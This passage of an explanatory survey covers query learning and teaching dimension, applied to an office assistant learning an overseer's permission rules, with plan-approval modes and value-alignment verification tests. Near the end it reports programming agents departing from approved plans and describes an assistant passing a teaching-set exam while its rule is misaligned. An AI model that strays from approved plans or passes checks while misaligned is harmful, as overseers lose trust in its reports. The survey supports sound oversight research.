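This difficulty arises when the system can ask only about a given set of real actions. The system can avoid it by also asking about invented ones. Suppose each quantity has k possible levels and the system may ask about any combination of them. Bshouty reports that, for a fixed number of quantities, the number of questions then grows only as a power of log k. But Kane and colleagues warn that invented cases can work badly with human annotators, citing 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum.

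For yes/no attributes, the number of questions needed depends on which weights are possible. If every weight is 0 or 1, the overseer forbids any action that has at least a set number of the attributes with weight 1. According to Bshouty, the number of questions then grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. If weights of −1 are also possible, because some attributes make an action safer, the number of questions grows exponentially. The overseer could give a weight of 1 to every attribute that one kind of action has and −1 to every attribute it lacks. Only that kind would reach the highest possible score, so a suitable limit would forbid it and nothing else. These weights therefore allow every single-exception rule.

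### Asking which of two actions is worse

Comparison questions, in which the system asks the overseer which of two actions is worse, can restore the logarithmic query counts. In the weighted-score model, the answer shows which action has the higher score, even if the overseer would allow both or forbid both.

Suppose 1,024 actions are arranged along a curve like the one above. The score rises to a single peak, the worst action, and then falls, although the peak may be at one end. The system asks the overseer to compare two neighbouring actions in the middle. The peak must be on the side of the worse one, so the answer rules out half of the actions. Ten comparisons find the worst action, and the system then asks whether it may take it. If the overseer says yes, the system may take any of the 1,024 actions, and it has asked 11 questions instead of 1,024. If the overseer says no, the system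 bisects on both sides of the peak to find where the forbidden stretch begins and ends, which takes at most 20 more questions.

Kane and colleagues give a method that works wherever the actions lie, as long as there are only two quantities. In each round, the system picks 30 unlabelled actions at random and asks the overseer whether it may take each one. It then uses at most 30 comparisons to find the worst action the overseer allows and the mildest one they forbid.

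From these answers, the system can work out the labels of many actions it never asked about. The worst allowed action in the sample has a higher score than the other allowed ones, so moving from it towards any of them lowers the score, as does any combination of such moves. The overseer must therefore allow every action in the wedge between these directions. The same reasoning in reverse gives a wedge of forbidden actions. In each round, the two wedges have at least an even chance of covering half or more of the actions still unlabelled. On average, the system asks at most about 120 × log₂ n questions in total.

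The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, but it is high even for a small set. For a million actions it is about 2,400 questions, or nearly seven hours of answers at ten seconds each. For 1,000 actions it is about 1,200, which is more than the system would need to ask about every action directly. The method is guaranteed to save questions only above roughly 1,200 actions, although it may need fewer in practice than the bound.

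With three or more quantities, comparison questions can be useless. Kane and colleagues construct sets of actions and single-exception rules in which every rule ranks the actions in the same order. The answers are then the same whichever rule the overseer has, so the system still has to ask about every action.

They also prove that comparisons work in higher dimensions if either no action comes too close to the limit or a short string of bits can describe each action, as with yes/no attributes. With N yes/no attributes, the number of questions needed to learn the labels of all 2ᴺ kinds of action grows at most in proportion to N² × (log₂ N)², whereas membership queries alone can take exponentially many. For 20 attributes, the formula gives about 7,500, compared with over a million kinds. For ten, it gives about 1,100, which is more than the 1,024 kinds. These figures leave out a constant factor,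 so they indicate only how the count grows. The result doesn't guarantee any saving for an assistant with four or ten attributes.

Two actions with almost equal scores are hard for the overseer to compare, and Kane and colleagues leave unreliable comparisons to future work. The overseer also has to judge all actions on one scale. If they allow one action and forbid another, but call the allowed one worse, no single score with a limit fits their answers, and the system should stop drawing conclusions from comparisons.

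Overseers could instead compare the attributes themselves. Ersek Uyanık's program accepts a ranking of criteria by importance and assumes that the person's rule respects it. For the office assistant, this would mean that replacing one risk with a more serious one never makes a forbidden action allowed. Among rules where adding a risk never makes a forbidden action allowed, a full ranking of five attributes reduces the number of possible rules from 7,581 to 118 and the minimum number of questions from 13 to 7. Sorting five attributes can take seven comparisons, which cancels the saving of six questions unless the overseer can give the whole ranking at once.

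## Showing the overseer a whole rule or a batch of actions

If the overseer forbids exactly one of 1,024 kinds of action, a system that asks about one action at a time may need 1,023 questions. It needs only one question if it can propose a complete rule, "the assistant may do anything", and have the overseer name an action that this rule gets wrong. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough if each can ask about a whole batch of actions. Both methods save questions because each answer covers many actions, which also makes each answer harder to give.

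### Proposing what most of the remaining rules agree on

Angluin describes a way to choose the proposals, based on a 1972 result by Barzdin and Freivald. The system proposes a rule that allows every action that most rules in the version space allow, and forbids the rest. If the overseer names a counterexample, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong about that action and can be ruled out. Starting from N rules, the system therefore needs at most log₂ N proposals.

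The payment limit, set in steps of 10 pounds, has 101 possible values. A payment of 500 pounds is allowed under 51 of them and a payment of 510 under only 50, so the system proposes a limit of 500. If the true limit is 380, the overseer can object to any payment from 390 to 500. Objecting to 500 leaves 50 possible limits, and objecting to 390 leaves 39. Six proposals are enough for any limit, even if the overseer always gives the least helpful counterexample.

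When exactly one kind of action is forbidden, each kind is allowed by all but one of the rules in the class, so the majority rule allows everything. The overseer can correct it only by naming the forbidden kind. But "allow everything" is not in the class, because every rule in the class forbids one kind. If the system may propose only rules from the class, it has to guess kinds one at a time, which can take N − 1 proposals, as in Section 1.

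One reason to accept this restriction is that a majority vote can produce something incoherent, as Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*. Suppose the system is learning how an overseer ranks three risks, and three possible rankings remain: money, data, publicity; data, publicity, money; and publicity, money, data. Two of the three put money above data, two put data above publicity, and two put publicity above money. The majority proposal is therefore circular, so it is not a ranking.

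Braverman and colleagues also show that the high count depends on the overseer giving the least useful counterexamples. When one kind is forbidden, a wrong guess differs from the target on only two kinds, the one the system guessed and the one the overseer forbids. An overseer who picks one of these two at random as the counterexample has an even chance of revealing the forbidden kind. The system then makes at most two wrong guesses on average, even with 1,024 kinds.

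The general result uses the Littlestone dimension, d. This is the largest number of questions the system could ask in a row, choosing each based on earlier answers, such that every possible series of answers still fits some rule in the class. It is 4 for secret lists of four attributes, because the overseer could answer the four one-attribute questions in any combination. It is 1 when exactly one kind is forbidden, because a single "no" identifies that kind. It never exceeds log₂ N.

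For any finite class, the expected number of proposals grows only in proportion to d if the choice of counterexample does not depend on which of the two rules is the overseer's. An overseer who goes through a fixed list of actions and reports the first mistake meets this condition, but one who reports forbidden actions and not needless refusals does not.

With yes/no labels, flagging a label as wrong gives as much information as correcting it. But if the labels are "allow", "ask" and "never", a flag leaves two possibilities. For k labels, Braverman and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows with d × k × log k instead of d.

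### Starting from the strictest rule

A system that acts on its proposed rules while still learning has a reason to be cautious, because proposing "allow everything" is an efficient way to query the overseer but acting on it is dangerous. Angluin gives a method whose proposals err only by being too strict, if "satisfies the formula" means "allowed".

The method applies to rules that consist of a set of conditions, all of which an action must meet. Each condition offers up to k alternatives, such as "uses no personal data, or stays inside the firm", and an action needs to satisfy only one of them. Logicians call this a k-CNF formula. The system proceeds as follows:

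1. Start with every possible condition of up to k alternatives. No action can meet them all, so this rule forbids everything.
2. Propose the current rule to the overseer.
3. If the overseer names an action that should be allowed, delete every condition that the action fails.
4. Repeat until the overseer accepts the rule.

The system never deletes a condition that belongs to the target, because every action the overseer allows meets that condition. Each proposal therefore forbids everything the target forbids, so the assistant can follow it in the meantime and err only by refusing permitted actions. Angluin shows that this method is also a form of majority vote in which a tie counts as "forbidden".

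Secret lists are the case k = 1, with conditions such as "spends no money". Suppose the overseer's list contains spending money and using personal data. The system first proposes a list of all four attributes. The overseer objects that the assistant should be able to email the price list to a client, so the system removes "goes outside the firm" and "cannot be undone". It then proposes the remaining two, and the overseer accepts. This takes two questions instead of the four in Section 3. If every counterexample has only one attribute, the process can take four.

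The guarantee fails if k is too small. Secret lists, for instance, cannot express the rule from Section 1 that forbids personal data only when it goes outside the firm. With k = 2, the system also considers pairs of attributes. Suppose it assumes that added risk never makes an action allowed. It then starts with ten prohibitions, four on single attributes and six on pairs:

| The overseer says the assistant may... | Prohibitions deleted | Left |
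|---|---|---|
| email the price list to a client | outside; cannot be undone; both together | 7 |
| look up a colleague's phone number | personal data | 6 |
| pay an outside supplier by a transfer it cannot reverse | money; money with outside; money with cannot be undone | 3 |
| pay a colleague's salary | personal data with money; personal data with cannot be undone | 1 |

Only the ban on sending personal data outside the firm is left, and the overseer accepts it as the fifth proposal. This target takes between 3 and 10 proposals, depending on the counterexamples. Counterexamples that combine many risks are the most useful, because each one deletes more prohibitions.

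The general method, in which the absence of an attribute can also count against an action, has at most (2n + 1)ᵏ conditions for n attributes. Each counterexample removes at least one condition, so Angluin gives (2n + 1)ᵏ as the limit on the number of proposals.

| Attributes | Kinds of action | Limit for k = 1 | Limit for k = 2 | Limit for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 21 | 441 | 9,261 |
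| 20 | 1,048,576 | 41 | 1,681 | 68,921 |

Each counterexample is a kind that the system did not yet allow, so there can never be more counterexamples than kinds. Some of these limits are higher than the number of kinds, which makes them useless. The assumption about added risk greatly reduces the number of conditions, to 210 for 20 attributes and k = 2.

All of this relies on the overseer naming an action that the proposed rule gets wrong. Suppose the overseer allows only one of the 1,024 kinds of action that ten yes-or-no attributes can describe. The system's first proposal forbids everything, so the only possible counterexample is the allowed kind, and naming it identifies the correct rule. Angluin proves that if the overseer only says "no, that's wrong", the system may need 1,023 questions, even if it can also ask about single actions.

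### Combining whole rules with single actions

A counterexample often includes details that have nothing to do with the objection. The system can identify the relevant ones by asking membership queries about variations on the counterexample. Kanade's *Learning with Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes Angluin's method for doing this when adding risk never makes a forbidden action permissible.

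Suppose there are ten attributes and the overseer again forbids only sending personal data outside the firm. The system proposes that nothing is forbidden. The overseer objects that the assistant must not email the payroll to an outside accountant. This action goes outside the firm, uses personal data and cannot be undone. The system asks about three variations:

- Would it be all right if the assistant could recall the message? (No.)
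- Would it be all right if the message stayed inside the firm? (Yes.)
- Would it be all right if it contained no personal data? (Yes.)

So being able to undo the action makes no difference, but the other two attributes are both essential. The system proposes to forbid that pair, and the overseer accepts. This takes two proposals and three membership queries, while Gainanov's method in Section 3 takes 13 membership queries. If the target has m smallest forbidden combinations, Angluin's method takes at most m + 1 proposals and m × n membership queries.

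These proposals start out too permissive, so the assistant should not act on them. The same method can run in the cautious direction by starting with "forbid everything" and asking which risks the overseer would accept in addition to those in an allowed action. The number of queries then depends on the number of largest allowed combinations, which may be much higher than the number of smallest forbidden ones. If ten attributes form five pairs and the overseer forbids having both attributes of any pair, there are 5 smallest forbidden combinations but 2⁵ = 32 largest allowed ones. The limit rises from 6 proposals and 50 membership queries to 33 proposals and 320 membership queries.

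Both query types are also useful for rules about sequences of steps. For example, after opening a personnel file, the assistant might be forbidden to send anything outside until a person has checked the draft. To follow this rule, it only has to track which of three situations it is in: nothing is waiting for a check, unchecked personal data is in use, or it has already broken the rule. Computer scientists call such a rule a regular language, and the situations are the states of a simple machine called a finite automaton.

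Angluin's L* algorithm from 1987 works out the states by asking about sequences. Two histories lead to different states if some continuation is acceptable after one but not the other. For example, sending an email outside is forbidden straight after opening the file but fine once someone has checked the draft, so these histories lead to different states. The system groups histories it cannot yet tell apart, proposes an automaton, and uses any counterexample to find a state it has missed. *Bounds in query learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2020) reports that the number of proposals grows in proportion to the number of states n, and membership queries in proportion to m × n², where m is the maximum length of a sequence. For three states and ten steps, m × n² is 90, leaving out a constant factor, while three kinds of step give 59,049 different ten-step sequences.

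An overseer can reduce the work further by indicating where a sequence went wrong. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) studies programs that check whether an input is valid and, if not, report where it failed. With this information, its algorithm always asks fewer questions than L* if the language has "dead" beginnings, which no continuation can make valid. The personnel-file rule has them, because later steps cannot undo a leak.

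Chase and Freitag also give a limit for any class of rules. It combines the Littlestone dimension d with the consistency dimension c, which measures how easily the system can recognise a labelling of all the actions that it may not propose. Any such labelling must contain some c labels that already fit no rule in the class, and c is the smallest number for which this is true. With both query types, the system needs at most

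(c − 1) × d + 1

questions if c is at least 2, and d + 1 if c is 1.

The proof shows where the product comes from. If the system can find an action for which either answer would lower d, it asks about that action. Otherwise, every action has one label that would leave d unchanged, and the system tries to propose all of those labels together. A counterexample to this proposal lowers d. If the proposal is not allowed, some set of c labels in it cannot all be right. Asking about c − 1 of the actions they label is enough to find a wrong label, which lowers d.

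For secret lists of four attributes, c is 3 and d is 4, so the limit is 9, more than the four questions needed. The formula is more informative when exactly one of 1,024 kinds is forbidden. Here d is 1. If the system may propose only rules from the class, c and the limit are both 1,024, because the system would have to check all 1,024 labels of "allow everything" to find that no rule fits them. Adding "allow everything" to the permitted proposals lowers both c and the limit to 2. A designer can therefore save more questions by widening what the system may propose than by improving its choice of questions.

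Language models can also learn from counterexamples, although they do not keep a list of remaining rules. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inferring patterns in strings of text. After each attempt, a program returned strings that the proposed pattern got wrong, and the model reviewed its earlier reasoning and tried again. Compared with ordinary prompting, this raised success on the hardest tasks in two collections from 3.2% to 38.1% and from 38.9% to 74.1%. Some counterexamples covered a whole group of strings, such as all those with any digit in a certain position. An overseer could similarly object to "any payment to a new supplier" instead of one payment. But the program could compare two patterns exactly, which a human overseer cannot do with a rule in their head.

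### Checking a proposal with random actions

Many researchers share Angluin's doubt that an expert can answer equivalence queries correctly. Kanade calls the teacher who answers them a "mathematical convenience", and Fernando and colleagues adapt their algorithm to work without such queries.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested people on a similar task. They showed 62 participants formal rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that followed the rule would win. Participants could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve rules, so they did well on valid ones but misjudged most of those that allowed a losing plan. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Presenting the rule as indented English text or a decision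 tree made no significant difference. A permission screen would not use the rules' technical notation, but the bias towards approval is a problem for any system that stops asking when the overseer says yes.

Angluin's substitute is to draw actions at random from those the assistant encounters in its work and ask the overseer about each one. If an answer contradicts the proposed rule, that action is the counterexample. If none does, the system accepts the rule.

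The number of checks follows from the tolerance ε and the failure chance δ. If a rule mislabels more than a share ε of actions, each check has a chance of less than 1 − ε of missing the problem. The chance that q checks all miss it is less than (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). The system may make several proposals, and each gives it another chance to accept a bad rule. For the i-th proposal, it therefore uses

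qᵢ = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

checks, rounded up. This brings the chance of wrongly accepting that proposal down to δ/2ⁱ. Since δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ, the total risk stays within δ, however many proposals the system makes.

With δ = 0.05 and ten seconds an answer, the checks take this long:

| Tolerance ε | Checks for the first proposal | Time | Checks for five proposals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
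| 0.05 | 74 | 12 minutes | 510 | 85 minutes |
| 0.01 | 369 | 1 hour | 2,540 | 7 hours |
| 0.0001 | 36,889 | 102 hours | 253,761 | 705 hours |

The figures for five proposals are upper limits, because the system can stop checking a proposal at the first disagreement. A rule that misjudges 10% of actions fails after ten checks on average. If the first four proposals are that bad and the fifth is right, the system needs about 690 checks at a tolerance of 0.01, instead of 2,540.

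The 369 random checks are useful for the office assistant, even though it could ask about each of its 16 kinds of action, because they show the overseer real actions in full detail. They can reveal that the four attributes leave something out, such as whether the recipient is a competitor. The calculation does not assume that the target is in the hypothesis class. A system that has found a secret list with four membership queries could follow them with 300 random checks, enough for a single proposal at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

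Complaints about an assistant already in use give a similar but rougher estimate of the error rate. Braverman and colleagues note that if the first counterexample appears only after n random actions, the error rate is probably around 1/n. If the overseer reviews everything the assistant does or refuses to do, and first objects to the 200th action, the rule is probably wrong about roughly 0.5% of actions.

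Random checks often miss rare actions. Suppose that wiping the shared drive comes up once in 10,000 actions. Then 369 checks have less than a 4% chance of including it, and even 2,540 checks have only a 22% chance. A rule that wrongly allows the wipe can easily pass, and would still be within the tolerance of 0.01.

Lowering ε to 0.0001 multiplies the number of checks by a hundred. The system can instead keep the same 369 checks and draw actions in proportion to how much harm a mistake would do, since Angluin's guarantee holds for any distribution of actions. If the overseer considers wiping the drive 1,000 times as serious as any other action, that action makes up about one in eleven checks. A rule that gets it wrong then has a weighted error of about 9% and is almost certain to fail a check. The guarantee now limits the share of possible harm from a rule's mistakes, instead of the share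 of actions it gets wrong.

Somebody has to supply the weights, though, and list the grave actions, including any that have never happened in that office. A danger nobody thought of gets no extra weight. If the list is short, the system can ask about every action on it and use random checks for the rest.

### Approving a batch or a plan

An overseer who cannot judge a whole rule may still be able to judge part of one. The system can ask whether every action in a set is allowed, which Angluin calls a subset query. If any action is not allowed, the overseer names one such action, or in a restricted version just says no. Angluin suggests that these queries may suit experts better than questions about single cases when a case is hard to fabricate, because the system can describe a group of cases in general terms.

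In Section 3, finding the one client out of 200 whom the assistant must not email could take 199 questions. With batches, the system first asks whether it may email all of the first 100. If the overseer says yes, the exception is among the other 100, and if they say no, it is among the first 100. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so eight questions are enough. For N actions, the number is log₂ N, rounded up.

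If there may be several exceptions, the system can ask about all the clients at once, find one exception by repeated halving, remove it and start again. Finding r exceptions among 200 clients this way takes at most 9r + 1 questions. That is 28 questions for three exceptions, but for more than 22 the method is no better than asking about each client separately.

Halving means the overseer answers fewer questions, but they don't necessarily read less. The eight batches contain about 200 names in total, so the overseer reads as much as if they had gone through the whole list once and named the client, which would have taken one question. Halving saves effort when the overseer can judge a batch from a description, such as "all clients in Scotland", without looking at each name.

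Batch questions could fill a gap in current products. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails, which users cannot always control, as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Some systems already group their requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes IsolateGPT, which bundles related operations into one decision, and ACE, which asks for approval of an abstract plan instead of each step. The coding agent Devin asks once about its plan and again about the finished changes.

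Claude Code, Codex and Cursor offer a similar plan mode. The agent reads the existing code and lists the files it intends to change and how, and the developer can revise the list before the agent starts. A developer who reads the plan properly and approves it is answering yes to a subset query. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers attach an objection to a particular part of a plan. In query-learning terms, this can turn a bare no into a counterexample. Developers also reject plans that are merely clumsy or unlikely to work, so a system should not treat every objection as a prohibition.

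An edited plan can be more informative than a rejected one. LangChain, software for building agents, lets users edit an action before approving it. If an overseer lowers a payment from 400 to 300 pounds and then approves it, the system learns that 300 is allowed and has some evidence that 400 is not.

When the order of steps matters, a plan is a single case, so approving it covers only that sequence. Approval is also of little use if the agent doesn't follow the plan. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow.

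*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that needs only one approval for a whole series of experiments. Before the series begins, the agent shows the operator the samples it may use, the objective, the method and a limit on the number of injections into the instrument. Nothing can run until the operator approves these terms. The system then checks each experiment against them without asking again.

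## Letting the overseer choose the examples

In the methods described so far, the overseer responds to actions and rules that the system proposes. An overseer who already knows the rule can often convey it faster by choosing some actions and labelling them, as a manager might show a new employee a few things to do and a few to avoid. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) works out the fewest examples a teacher needs to convey a rule this way.

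### Teaching sets

A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled actions that fits this rule and no other rule in the hypothesis class. Once the system has seen it, only the target remains in the version space. Let TD(f) be the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule f. The teaching dimension of a class is the figure for the rule that is hardest to teach:

TD(C) = max { TD(f) : f in C }.

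Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for any learner whose final rule fits every example. Without this condition, the overseer and the system could agree on a code in which an example about the seventh client stands for the seventh rule on a list, regardless of how that example is labeled.

Suppose the office assistant's designers now describe actions by 40 risk attributes, and the overseer's secret list contains only "uses personal data". Two examples teach this rule:

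- The assistant may take an action that has all 39 other attributes.
- The assistant may not take an action that uses personal data and has no other attribute.

The permission clears 39 attributes at once, and the prohibition shows that the remaining one is on the list. A system that asks about one attribute at a time needs 40 questions, which takes nearly seven minutes at ten seconds per answer. Teaching is therefore faster if the overseer can think of each of the two examples in less than 200 seconds.

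No method can guarantee fewer than 40 questions for every list, but a system that assumes the list is short can ask fewer when it is. If only one attribute is listed, the system needs eight questions. It first asks about an action with all 40 attributes, and the overseer says no. It then finds the listed attribute by halving the candidates six times, and asks one more question to confirm that the other 39 are harmless. Bshouty traces this idea to Robert Dorfman, who wrote in 1943 about pooling soldiers' blood samples to test for syphilis.

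Goldman and Kearns prove that the smallest teaching set for a list of r attributes out of n has r + 1 examples, or n if every attribute is on the list. It consists of one allowed action with every harmless attribute and one forbidden action for each listed attribute. A list of 39 or 40 attributes takes 40 examples, so the teaching dimension of the whole class is 40, the same as the number of questions. Teaching takes fewer examples than that only when the list has fewer than 39 attributes.

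For a payment limit, the overseer needs two examples: the assistant may pay 380 pounds but not 390. Bisection took seven questions. If the limit could be any number of pence up to 1,000 pounds, bisection would take 17, while two examples would still be enough.

A rule that sets a lower and an upper limit on each of d quantities takes at most 2 + 2d examples. Suppose the assistant may book meetings that start between 9:00 and 16:00 and last between 15 and 60 minutes. The overseer approves a 15-minute meeting at 9:00 and a 60-minute meeting at 16:00. They then reject four meetings, each breaking a different limit by the smallest possible step.

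If adding risk never makes a forbidden action allowed, the best examples are the least risky forbidden actions and the riskiest allowed ones, since the other labels follow from these. Section 3 described an overseer who judges actions by ten attributes and forbids only sending personal data outside the firm. Gainanov's method found this rule in 13 questions, but the overseer can teach it with three examples: a forbidden action whose only attributes are using personal data and sending data outside the firm, the riskiest action without personal data, which is allowed, and the riskiest action that stays inside the firm, which is also allowed.

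### One exception or none

An overseer who forbids exactly one of 1,024 kinds of action can teach the rule with a single example, the forbidden kind. But Angluin's adversary can force a questioner to ask 1,023 questions.

If the overseer might also have no objections, the class gains one rule and its teaching dimension rises from 1 to 1,024, because the overseer must label every kind to show that nothing is forbidden (Section 2). Goldman and Kearns show that no class of 1,025 rules can have a higher teaching dimension, since one example per wrong rule is always enough.

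They also prove that in all such extreme cases, where the teaching dimension is one less than the number of rules, removing the hardest rule lowers it to 1. Goschin calculates that even with the hardest rule included, the average over all 1,025 rules in this class is still just under two examples.

An overseer who objects to nothing therefore cannot show this quickly with examples. They would have to say so in general terms, which amounts to answering an equivalence query or approving one batch that contains everything.

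### From teaching to questioning

The teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of membership queries. Suppose a method can identify every rule in the class with at most q questions, and the overseer has the rule that is hardest to teach. When the method finishes, that rule is the only one in the class that fits the overseer's answers, so the questions and answers form a teaching set for it. Every teaching set for that rule has at least TD(C) examples, so q is at least TD(C).

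Section 3 used the same argument for risks that only add up. The smallest teaching set for the rule that forbids actions with three or more of the four attributes has 10 examples, so no method can guarantee fewer than 10 questions.

When exactly one kind is forbidden, however, the bound is only 1. It underestimates the difficulty because it considers only rules in the class C, while the adversary answers as if nothing were forbidden, which is a rule outside C. *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) introduced the extended teaching dimension, ETD(C), which also covers labellings outside the class. For any labelling h of all the actions, whether or not it is in C, a specifying set is a set of actions on which at most one rule in C agrees with h. ETD(C) is the size of the smallest specifying set for the labelling that needs the most actions.

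For "allow everything" in the single-exception class, a specifying set must contain 1,023 of the 1,024 kinds, because with any fewer, at least two possible exceptions would remain.

| Class, with ten attributes | Examples for the easiest rule | Examples for the hardest rule (TD) | ETD | Questions needed at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden if any attribute on a secret list is present | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
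| Added risk never makes an action allowed | 1 | 462 | 462 | 462 |
| Exactly one kind of action is forbidden | 1 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| At most one kind of action is forbidden | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Any rule at all | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

In all five classes, the extended teaching dimension equals the number of questions. That is not always so, but the two can't be very far apart. Let Q be the number of membership queries that the best method needs in the worst case. For an extended teaching dimension of at least 2, Bshouty gives the bounds

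max(ETD, log₂|C|) ≤ Q ≤ ETD × log₂|C| / log₂ETD + ETD.

The lower bound holds because an adversary can answer according to the hardest labelling, h. After fewer than ETD questions, at least two rules still fit the answers.

A simpler method gives a first upper bound of about ETD × log₂|C| questions. The system finds a specifying set for the majority rule from Section 4 and asks about each action in it. If all the answers match the majority rule, only one rule remains. If an answer differs, it eliminates at least half of the rules, and the system starts again with the rest. Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, prove a similar bound, ETD × ln|C| with the logarithm rounded up.

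To divide by log₂ETD, the system first asks about any action on which a sizable minority of the rules disagrees with the rest. It uses a specifying set only when no such action exists, so the rules agree almost unanimously about every action. An answer that contradicts the majority then eliminates nearly all the rules instead of just half.

When one kind among 1,024 is forbidden, the true number of questions is 1,023. The sharper formula gives about 2,046, and the bound of Balcázar and colleagues gives 7,161. Bshouty reports that Moshkov constructed classes that need as many questions as the sharper formula allows, up to a constant factor, so no general bound in terms of the same two quantities can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In *Optimal Quantum-Classical Separations for Exact Learning*, Arunachalam, Gilani and Mande (2026) prove a version for randomised methods that may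 fail up to a third of the time. Their version replaces the extended teaching dimension with a fractional variant that is never larger and can be smaller.

### When silence counts as an answer

In ordinary life, people convey "nothing is forbidden" by not forbidding anything. The recursive teaching model, which Sandra Zilles and colleagues proposed in 2011, allows for this by letting the teacher and the learner share an order of rules:

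1. Find the rules with the smallest teaching sets and remove them from the class.
2. Among the rules that are left, find those that are now easiest to tell apart from the others, and remove them too.
3. Continue until no rules remain.

The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any step requires. Suppose at most one of 1,024 kinds of action is forbidden. Each rule that forbids one kind takes one example to teach, so all of these rules go in the first step. "Nothing is forbidden" is then the only rule left, and teaching it takes no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, although the ordinary teaching dimension is 1,024.

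The system infers that the overseer would have mentioned any forbidden kind of action. This is dangerous if the overseer forgot one or stopped partway through the lesson, because the system then treats the omission as permission.

The same approach is much safer for secret lists. The empty list is removed first, because permitting an action with all 40 attributes identifies it. After that, the overseer can identify any one-attribute list by permitting an action with the other 39 attributes. The same process continues through longer lists, so the overseer can teach any list with one example. They show the riskiest action they allow, and the system forbids every attribute missing from it. If they show a less risky action than they could have, the system refuses too much instead of too little.

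Researchers have compared the recursive teaching dimension with the VC dimension to find out whether a class that is easy to learn from random examples must also be easy to teach. The VC dimension largely determines how many randomly drawn examples a learner needs. It is the size of the largest set of actions that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for payment limits and 40 for secret lists of 40 attributes.

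Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, prove that a finite class of VC dimension d has a recursive teaching dimension of at most

39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

The bound does not depend on the number of actions or rules, and the best earlier bound of this kind grew exponentially with d. But the new bound is too loose to be useful for the office assistant. For secret lists of ten attributes, its limit is 3,901 examples, even though there are only 1,024 kinds of action and one example is enough.

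A much lower bound may hold. Simon and Zilles (2015) asked in *Open Problem* whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most a constant times d. The highest ratio of recursive teaching dimension to d that Hu and colleagues report for any known class is 5/3, and they find that in randomly drawn classes the recursive teaching dimension is almost always below the VC dimension. Each step of their proof adds more examples than the last, but a linear bound would need every step to add at most a fixed number.

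The question still appears to be open in late 2026. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (2025) and *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) both treat the linear bound as a conjecture. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) concerns a different measure, which requires only that no two rules both fit each other's chosen examples.

### Testing a system that already has a rule

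An overseer can also use a teaching set to test an assistant that a supplier says already follows the firm's rule. The overseer asks the assistant to label the actions in the rule's teaching set. If the assistant's rule is in the hypothesis class and the assistant gets every label right, its rule must be the target. For the list that contains only "uses personal data", this test has two questions, even with 40 attributes. Random testing at a tolerance of 0.01 would take about 300 questions and would show only that the rule is probably almost right.

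Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, study such exams for robots and compare them to a driving test. In their setting, a reward function measures how good each situation is for the human. A robot is aligned if its behavior is the best possible under that function, or within ε of the best in every situation. They look for a short test, the same for every robot, that separates aligned robots from the rest.

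For most of their exact tests, Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise some reward function. They also assume that the robot's and the human's reward functions are weighted sums of the same k features. One query is enough if the tester can read the robot's weights, and k queries are enough if the robot reports its reward for individual situations. The tester can also ask which of two courses of action the robot prefers.

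They show that two queries can verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same situations and reward function. The number of queries needed to learn the reward function from scratch grows with log|S| + log(1/ε), where |S| is the number of situations. For a million situations and ε = 0.001, this is about 30, ignoring constant factors.

The comparison counts queries, regardless of how much information each answer contains. In both cases, each query places the robot in a specially built environment and returns what it would do in every situation there. With a million situations, the answers in the two-query test contain two million entries. In the office example, this would mean inventing two offices and obtaining the assistant's complete plan of behaviour in each.

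Testing is harder when the tester can only watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment without further assumptions, because a robot that acts at random might choose correctly every time. If half of the actions are acceptable in each situation, such a robot passes a ten-question test about once in a thousand attempts.

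Researchers tried several tests in simple grid worlds. In one world, the robot was supposed to reach a green square while avoiding water and unnecessary walking. Two questions about which route it preferred were enough to verify whether any rational robot was aligned with this goal. Tests based only on the robot's actions were less reliable. Asking about situations where a wrong move would have serious consequences produced many redundant questions. A method that asked about every step along a few informative routes was nearly always accurate, while a shorter test passed more misaligned robots.

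In a driving simulator, the tester's values were not written down, so a program inferred them from comparisons between pairs of drives. With simulated human answers, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of these tests needed only six of the 100 comparisons collected. Collecting more than 50 comparisons improved accuracy very little. In a small pilot with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%. Brown and colleagues leave a full user study to future work.

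An exam based on a teaching set fails if the assistant's rule lies outside the class. Suppose the assistant refuses to use personal data unless the action also spends money. It correctly refuses the action whose only attribute is "uses personal data", and correctly accepts the action with the other 39 attributes. It passes the exam, yet it would make payments that use personal data, which the overseer forbids.

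### What teaching asks of the overseer

The overseers in Section 1 could judge individual actions without being able to write down their rule. Teaching is harder because they have to name the riskiest action they would allow. To do that, they must already know which attributes are harmless, which is most of what the system has to learn.

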